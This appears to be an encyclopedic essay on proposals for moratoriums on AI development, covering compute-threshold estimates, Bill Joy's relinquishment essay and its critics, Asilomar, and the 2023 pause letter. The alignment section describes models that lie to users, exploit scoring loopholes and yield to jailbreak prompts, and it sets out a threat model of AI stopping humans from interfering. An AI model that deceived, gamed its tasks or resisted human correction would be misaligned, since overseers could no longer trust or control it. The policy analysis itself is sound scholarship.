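# Calls for a moratorium on AI development, from Bill Joy and Eliezer Yudkowsky to Stop AI

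## What a moratorium on AI would restrict

A moratorium on AI development is a temporary or indefinite stop, agreed or imposed, on some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. A pause is a moratorium meant to end after a fixed time or once stated conditions are met. A slowdown lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities improve. Such proposals go back at least to 2000, when the American computer scientist Bill Joy argued for giving up some technologies, which he called relinquishment. They became common from 2023, first among researchers and campaigners and then, in 2026, among the heads of the largest AI companies. They usually target frontier models, which are at or near the most capable level of their time.

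### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, describes how developers build a model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as correct mathematics. Finally, they add other software and release the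 system, either as a service they control or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

The training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and most proposals target its pre-training stage because that work is hard to hide. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the chips fill large buildings that draw a lot of power. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. A rule about the size of pre-training would therefore restrict less of the progress than it would have in 2023.

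### Estimating the size of a training run

The standard measure of a training run is its total FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Developers know roughly what this total will be before they start, because they must plan around the chips they can get. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government programme, describes a typical case. The team had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, estimated how many FLOP they would supply, and chose the model's design to fit that budget. A regulator could have asked for the estimate before training began.

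The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two ways of working it out. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually achieve. In the European Commission's own example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and half of it in use, come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The other way starts from the model:

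FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The network uses about two to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and the algorithm uses about four more to work backwards and calculate how the weights should change.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the numbers needed for a worked example in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that only some of the network, 49 billion parameters, is active for any one token. For such models the formula takes active parameters only, as another developer's report, *Thomson* (2026), explains. So:

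6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting in all 1.6 trillion parameters would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times too much.

The result is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act applies stricter rules, but it is too close to show which side the model is on. The European Commission allows estimates a 30% margin of error, and the calculation above leaves out post-training. DeepSeek post-trained V4-Pro by building separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The Commission's rules count most computation that adds to a model's abilities, including the generation of private synthetic data that the developer later discards, but they exclude the training of any "parent" model used in distillation. On a plain reading, much of DeepSeek's post-training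 would not count.

The hardware method is also difficult for outsiders because they may know how many chips a company has but not how heavily it uses them. For its large model, *Thomson* used utilisation rates measured while training the small one, which gave about 2.2 times as much computation as a cautious flat guess of 30%. An inspector can probably tell a run of 10²³ FLOP from one of 10²⁵, but would need the developer's cooperation to tell 0.9 × 10²⁵ from 1.1 × 10²⁵.

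A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated as training runs grow. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists a run of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, which newer models may well have passed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, on the median estimate. Such a relative threshold is convenient for a regulator who wants to monitor the leading developers, but it can't cap training computation because it rises with the largest run.

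### Alignment, superintelligence and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Doubt about how well anyone can do this motivates the longest of the proposed moratoriums. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt, trace the difficulty to the training process. An automated process, rather than a programmer, sets a model's hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them why the model did something, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. As evidence, the researchers cite models that lie to users, exploit loopholes in the tasks they are scored on, and can still be pushed by cleverly worded requests into doing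 what their developers tried to prevent.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies have said they want to build it. Many researchers worry that it could arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, AI could advance too quickly for anyone to test or regulate it. Scher and colleagues think this process might lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they cite forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Their proposal would therefore stop development well short of superintelligence, before AI can take over AI research.

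The fear of losing control combines these ideas. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe loss of control as AI systems with unintended goals disempowering humanity, potentially to the point of extinction. The argument depends on four steps: developers build systems much more capable than people; they fail to give those systems the aims they wanted; the systems then have a reason to stop humans from interfering or building rivals, or they pursue goals that leave no room for human survival; and by then nobody can correct the mistake. The misbehaviour of present models supports the second step, but those models could not seize power if they tried. Expecting the same faults to persist in much stronger systems is an extrapolation, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view of how hard alignment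 is. They also point out that someone could want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, new biological weapons or a war set off by an AI race.

### Four questions that separate the proposals

People who share these worries can still want very different rules. They disagree mostly about what a rule should restrict, whom it should bind, how long it should last, what should end it, and how to enforce it.

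The most obvious restriction is a cap on training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute in the DeepSeek example. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not by itself pause AI, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. Anyone who wants a complete stop therefore has reason to restrict research as well, which is much more intrusive. The measures Barnett and colleagues list include bans on particular lines of algorithmic work, surveillance of AI researchers' computers, and tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for.

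Other proposals would restrict hardware. A government can limit the production of AI chips, which only a few dozen advanced factories make, or require owners to keep large numbers of chips in registered data centres under supervision. Barnett and colleagues see an advantage in halting chip production, since rival states could each check independently that no new cutting-edge chips were appearing. Existing chips would keep working, however. Rules on release are narrower still, since they can stop a company from publishing a model's weights, which nobody could later recall, but leave it free to train the model and use it in-house.

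A moratorium could also restrict the use of existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime with compute thresholds, monitored data centres, tracked chip production and limits on research. People could keep using current systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. A later moratorium might have to cover more, because if developers had already built a dangerous system, authorities would have to monitor its use too, including on small groups of chips.

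A moratorium could apply to one company, one or more countries, or the whole world. A developer that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. A few months could still be enough to test a particular model, but people who expect alignment to take decades would need a worldwide moratorium.

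A time limit is the simplest way to end a moratorium, since everyone can agree on the date. The open letter of March 2023 asked for at least six months. But the date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect the moratorium to lapse can also spend the pause preparing, and unused computing power might build up (a compute overhang) and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards.

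Alternatively, a moratorium could last until a condition is met. Finke distinguishes conditions that relax an agreement, for example by raising the permitted size of a training run, from those that end it. A council of experts might judge whether alignment methods work, but governments would first have to agree on the exact question to ask, and might reject the answer. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy the wording of a condition whether or not the risk had fallen. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, contains criteria for voiding it entirely. Finke recommends a compromise with a fixed first period, a new organisation to write the conditions for what follows, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Even a ban with no end condition need not be permanent, because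 the parties to a treaty can always end it if they all consent.

A moratorium can rest on a public promise, enforced only by the embarrassment of breaking it. A national law can add licences, inspections and fines. Between states, the hard part is checking that each party complies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine technical limits on training, a system for tracing chips, and regulators with the authority to act. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that authorities could track chip shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology, but that chips that report their own location or limit their own use had no working prototypes. If a state cheats, the usual remedies are sanctions and diplomatic pressure. Finke also mentions a more ambitious design in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure,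 and any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

The table gives a typical version of each kind of proposal. Actual ones often mix the rows.

| | What it restricts | Whom it binds | How long it lasts and what ends it | How it works in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training runs above a stated size or capability | Frontier developers, in one country or several | A set number of months or years; the date ends it | Public commitments, or a government order if companies refuse |
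| Conditional pause | Large training runs, often with some research | At least the countries that lead in AI | Until a stated test is met, such as expert agreement that development is safe | Licensing at home; chip tracking and inspections between states |
| Slowdown | The rate of improvement, for example through a ceiling that rises in steps | Leading companies or countries, ideally with their closest rivals | Open-ended; the parties adjust the pace as evidence comes in | Agreed limits, with audits or regulation |
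| Indefinite ban | Large training runs, related research and unmonitored concentrations of chips | All countries | No end date; the parties would have to agree to lift it | A treaty with inspections and sanctions, and in some versions sabotage or force |

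## Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies, 2000

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published an essay in which Bill Joy argued that some technologies, including intelligent machines, were too dangerous to develop. Joy was a computer designer who had led the work on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and become its chief scientist. He had also co-chaired the US President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (Karin, 2000).

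Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting with the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar after a technology conference and met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil told them that technological change would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered predictions like Kurzweil's science fiction, but he took these seriously because Kurzweil had a record of building what he imagined, including the first reading machine for the blind.

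Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski wrote that people would hand over more and more decisions because machines decided better, until society became too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If humans kept control, it would belong to a small elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions criminally insane but thought the reasoning needed an answer. Joy found a similar prediction in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace humans much as North American mammals had displaced South American marsupials.

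### Why Joy wanted limits on knowledge

Joy's essay is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. He compared these technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale work. He expected the newer technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so a small group could cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone. Companies were also developing the newer technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed most of the older weapons in their own laboratories.

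Joy worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can keep multiplying after its maker loses control of it. He feared that genetic engineering could lead to a plague, released by accident or on purpose, and that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", tiny replicators that out-compete living things and destroy the biosphere. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had described the gray goo danger in the 1980s. Joy also feared that intelligent robots might become a rival species once they could make improved copies of themselves.

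Joy thought molecular assemblers, the machines in the gray goo scenario, were likely within 20 years and intelligent robots were possible by 2030. Nobody has built such an assembler. AI has come much closer to his timetable, though mostly as software in data centres and without robots that build more robots.

Joy had set out much of this in a short talk of October 1999, which appeared in print as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). There he asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. In the essay he went further and called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He reached this position by ruling out the alternatives. He rejected space colonisation because most of humanity would stay behind and the emigrants might take the danger with them. He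 rejected defences because he thought they would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself.

If knowledge is the only scarce ingredient, as Joy argued, guarding materials won't prevent misuse, and anyone can copy a discovery once it is public. The restriction therefore has to come before the discovery. This is a much stronger demand than a ban on building or using a technology, and it depends heavily on two premises. The first is that defences are hopeless, which Joy supported mainly by analogy with missile defence. The second is that knowledge is enough, which has been wrong so far for frontier AI because a leading training run also needs a lot of money and hardware. In this respect training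 resembles uranium enrichment, so later proposals, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's in 2023 for a worldwide shutdown, could target computing hardware. Published model weights do fit Joy's description, because anyone can copy them.

Joy never listed what he wanted people to give up. He wrote that they would first have to agree on what they wanted and where they were headed, and might then understand what to relinquish. He did not object to everything in the fields he named. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Critics often responded as if he had called for abandoning whole fields. His essay doesn't quite do that, but it also doesn't make clear where he would draw the line.

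### The atomic scientists and the renunciation of biological weapons

Joy based his warning on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists had joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. They went ahead with the first test although an early calculation had suggested it might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. After the war, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked with others on a plan for countries to hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States presented a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but it failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded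 that a project can continue through momentum after the reason for starting it has gone, and that an arms race is very hard to end once it begins.

Joy cited biological weapons as an example of successful relinquishment. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them, without preconditions, a decision that President Richard Nixon announced in 1969. According to Joy, American officials realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others, including terrorists, could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if nobody developed them. Two treaties followed, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Joy hoped that getting rid of nuclear weapons as well would build a habit of relinquishment.

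The example is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Joy did not discuss the programme, although Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted to it in 1992.

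The breach doesn't make the American decision a mistake. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up germ weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. For the same reason, the case is a poor guide to AI or genetics, where the technology is worth a great deal to whoever keeps it. More important for Joy's argument, the United States continued defensive research, and the convention permits work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. Governments renounced a use of biology but kept the knowledge, which Joy wanted given up.

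### Inspections and an oath for scientists

Joy accepted that a promise to relinquish a technology would have to be verified. He wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He reasoned that verification becomes harder as forbidden work gets harder to tell apart from legitimate work. In 1945 the difference was fairly clear, because civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. There is no such signal to detect at a biotechnology company's laboratory. Joy expected strong resistance because inspectors would have to examine trade secrets and private activity, and he suggested new protections for intellectual property to make this openness tolerable.

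The biological weapons treaty was also an odd model here because it had no inspectors. Diplomats were still negotiating a protocol to add inspections when Joy wrote, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty, which does have inspectors, would have been a better model.

He also asked scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, even if they suffered for it. He cited Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. When Joy repeated the idea at a conference in Maine, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* noted that a London group had already proposed such an oath. Whistleblowing is probably the more useful half of the suggestion, because an oath restrains only the people who take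 it seriously, while someone inside a secret project can reveal what an inspector would miss.

### Would a ban only move the work elsewhere?

The philosopher Max More wrote one of the angriest replies, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. More argued that relinquishment could not work and that it would be wrong even to try.

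He argued that relinquishment was impractical because six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible developers and leave the most powerful tools to the hateful and the authoritarian. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up development so that they would have the best defences.

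Kurzweil (2000) made a related argument in his own reply, *Promise + Peril*. He predicted that banning broad fields would push them underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would slow the work and terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He added that miniaturisation was leading to nanotechnology through countless separate projects across many industries, so it was hardly a single field that anyone could close.

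The Soviet programme supports this in part. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme despite a ban, and the leak at Sverdlovsk is a fair example of what happens when nobody outside can check a laboratory's safety. Both show that a ban needs inspections. But a superpower with military plants and a big budget ran the programme, so the case is weak evidence about terrorists. It also doesn't show that the world would have been safer without the treaty, since both superpowers might then have run such programmes openly.

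How far the objection applies depends on what the work requires. If one skilled person can make a dangerous pathogen in a modest laboratory, More and Kurzweil are largely right, and a law will mainly stop people who obey laws. If the work takes a large factory and thousands of specialists, it is much harder to hide, and secrecy slows it by cutting it off from suppliers, customers and outside researchers. A ban needs the consent only of the governments that control the scarce inputs, whereas More assumed it needs the consent of every person on Earth. The record on nuclear weapons is mixed, since nine states have them but many more could have built them.

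More began his ethical case by comparing Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal loss. More thought relinquishment would neither greatly lower the chance of extinction nor require little sacrifice, though he conceded that if it did both, it would be the rational and moral choice. Billions of people suffered from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that happens one person at a time.

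The comparison reveals a real gap in Joy's argument. Joy had cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. Neither figure indicates how much relinquishment would reduce the danger, and nobody can weigh relinquishment against the cures without knowing that. But More was also guessing when he estimated that global relinquishment had practically no chance of success. He added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for someone who values the free search for knowledge. Readers who don't share that value have little reason to accept his conclusion, particularly since losing the gamble would also kill people who never agreed to it.

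### Kurzweil's narrower alternative

Kurzweil agreed with Joy more than their public argument suggested. He thought the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who called the scenarios impossible. He wrote that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a category of work to give up.

Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment. He cited a proposal by Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, that nanotechnologists agree not to build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. He also mentioned a ban on physical replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In the broadcast architecture, a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a replicator would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so it could not multiply by itself if it escaped. Kurzweil acknowledged that this would not work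 for living organisms, which carry their own genetic code.

His other measures were regulation, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He offered computer viruses as a test case, since they also replicate and people had once feared they would destroy computer networks. He claimed, without giving a calculation, that antivirus defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computing. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and answered that society would respond far more intensely to something that did.

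But intensity may not be enough. An engineer can restore a computer from a backup and send out a software fix within days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and distribute, and it can't bring back the dead. Joy thought even the defense against computer viruses had succeeded partly through luck. In an interview published as *Joy After Sun* (Schlender, 2003), he noted that a recent virus could have wiped people's hard disks with one more line of code.

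Compared with the ban in Joy's essay, a narrow ban has the advantage of preserving most of the medical benefits, and it is easier to enforce because inspectors can check for a specified kind of device more easily than for a kind of knowledge. But it works only if someone can identify the dangerous step in advance, and other critics doubted that anyone could. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) to the "arrogant notion" that human logic can anticipate the effects of people's actions. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar argument in a debate with Joy, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Weapons and Hope* summarised in 2003. He said that nobody can predict the extent of a major development's risks or benefits in its early stages, so scientists should go ahead and deal with dangers when they appear. He pointed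 to biologists who had given up some applications of genetics without stopping the science.

Uncertainty about a technology's effects favours going ahead less clearly than Dyson and Dertouzos supposed, because the first serious accident might be too large to learn from. Waiting for dangers to appear is sensible when a technology's failures are local, but Joy argued that self-replication could make some failures spread.

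### Social institutions as brakes

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of "tunnel vision" for focusing on the technology and leaving out the people around it. Joy had written that the world was entering the new century with no brakes. Brown and Duguid thought it had many, including courts, regulators, markets, protest movements and professional networks.

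Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, cited the history of nuclear power. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a small reactor in every home. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 existed by then. Accidents, local opposition, regulation and treaties had all held the industry back. Genetically modified food seemed to be meeting similar obstacles. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated.

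They also questioned whether replication could so easily get out of control. Anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, and people can change those surroundings, as they did when sanitation curbed infectious disease. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. They argued that artificial replicators would at first be fragile and need carefully controlled conditions. In their view, Joy had gone from laboratory simulations to a ruined biosphere as if the steps between were trivial. Their scepticism about nanotechnology has held up well.

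Their confidence about AI's limits has not held up. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that robotics experts at a conference in 2000 rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Machine learning has since overtaken the first two claims, and the third reported only the opinions of those polled. Their example of modified food also held only in part, since European consumers resisted it but farmers in the Americas kept planting modified soybeans and maize.

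These errors don't undermine the broader argument, but it supports Joy more than Brown and Duguid allowed. Social brakes work when somebody applies them, and Joy was asking for such brakes in the form of treaties, regulators and alarmed scientists. Brown and Duguid described his remedy as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, leaving out the international verification he also proposed. They did admit that warnings like his can stir people to prevent the predicted disasters.

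The harder problem is that public resistance can come too late. Opposition to nuclear power grew after accidents that most people survived, and shoppers could refuse genetically modified food because it was sold openly. Neither kind of resistance would do much about a secret laboratory or a first accident that nobody could contain. Brown and Duguid proposed inventing new institutions, as Americans had done in the early twentieth century and again after the atomic bomb. They also warned that exaggerating a threat can itself do harm, because frightened societies give up civil liberties. This is a serious objection to both a worldwide inspection regime and Kurzweil's police surveillance.

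### What came of the call

Joy got the discussion he had asked for. By October 2000 Joy was giving at least one talk a week on the subject, according to Dixon (2000) in *Our Technological Future*. Dixon also noted that Joy offered few practical measures. Policy mostly went against his proposal. In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion for the field over four years, though it also called for a study of responsible development that would consider self-replicating machines.

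Joy left Sun in September 2003. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything he had written and that few of the criticisms had been well considered. He had written two manuscripts while trying to turn the essay into a book. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second contained his recommendations, and he held it back because he was not satisfied with them. The essay had described a verification regime, but by this time he wanted scientific communities to police themselves, with international organisations promoting ethical conduct, and he said he was not asking government to do it. He said it would take a "catastrophe" to make scientists accept being told what to do.

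In The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil still insisted that nobody could stop these technologies and that broad relinquishment distracted from building defences. Two years later, he and Joy agreed on one case. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome extremely foolish. They argued that an attacker with the design of an atomic bomb would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, but one with the genome could modify an ordinary flu virus.

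Kurzweil and Joy proposed that researchers publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helped to explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the full sequence only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. They wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications, and they called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses. This combination of a narrow restriction on one kind of information and a large defensive programme was close to Kurzweil's position in 2000. It also kept part of Joy's position, since it restricted knowledge. Supporters of publication had replied that the same data could help scientists worldwide detect and resist the next pandemic. The genome was already public, and Kurzweil and Joy conceded that withdrawing it would be like getting horses back into the barn.

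## The open letter for a six-month pause, March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4. This demand was much more specific than Joy's. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 on 14 March. The letter is dated 22 March and became public on the 28th.

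The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that would start immediately and last at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and researchers could keep working to make those systems safer and more reliable.

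The institute argued that AI labs were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It listed dangers including propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. It also cited OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need outside review before training new systems, and might need to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute argued that this point had come.

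### What the six months were for

During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols were to ensure that any system built under them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard for a criminal conviction, and nobody in 2023 knew how to meet it for a large language model. The supporting footnote cites an OECD principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker requirement.

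Developers would also help governments set up new regulators, track advanced systems and large pools of computing power, and make companies liable for harm their AI caused. The institute also wanted watermarks for synthetic media and public money for safety research.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, conceded that all this would take longer than six months. The institute hoped a pause would get rival companies to coordinate and help build political will for the rest. But it did not say what the labs should do if six months passed without protocols. The letter's call for a pause of "at least" six months allowed for an extension, but nobody had the job of deciding on one.

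The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute answered that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no number. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training computation secret, so outsiders could not have set the threshold at exactly that level. Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A government could have picked a round number instead, as the EU later did with 10²⁵ FLOP, but doing so would have used up some of the six months.

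### The Asilomar precedent

As a precedent, the institute cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The worry began with the biochemist Paul Berg, who had joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, to genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that the tumour genes might get into living *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he held off on further experiments.

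By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put working antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

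The conference met in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants wanted the research to go ahead under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The guidelines set a level of physical containment for each kind of experiment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. They also set a level of biological containment, which for riskier work meant using *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

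The comparison with AI works in some respects. About seven months passed between the letter in *Science* and the conference, close to the six months the institute wanted for AI. The biologists stopped only some experiments, acted before anyone was harmed, and used the time to start writing rules under which the field flourished. The objections were also similar. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would delay progress against cancer, and said scientists should accept some risk.

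But the people who called for the recombinant DNA moratorium were doing the research themselves. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thought this was why the public trusted them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines, whereas the AI labs depended on companies and investors that wanted better models. Microsoft had put a further $10 billion into OpenAI that January. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for the disputes of 2004, partly because they were so often "beset with economic self-interest".

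Historians of Asilomar also disagree about how well it worked. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on AI and genomics, attributes the loosening of the restrictions to competitive pressure, while Berg and the National Library of Medicine emphasise the good safety record, and both could be true. *Trust in Science* adds that the scientists acted partly from fear that a public debate would lead to much harsher limits on their work. The moratorium was short and the danger turned out to be small, so we don't know whether it would have held for years against large commercial rewards.

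### Who signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because, as he wrote in TIME, the letter was "asking for too little".

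The letter had more than 1,100 signatures in its first days and more than 1,800 by 31 March. Channel Futures' *OpenAI CEO, Elon Musk and a Channel Partner Talk Generative AI Opportunities* put the total above 27,000 in mid-May. The total passed 30,000 by September and stood at 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly all the signatures came in the first six months.

Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people added false names to the list of signatories. These included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying signatures.

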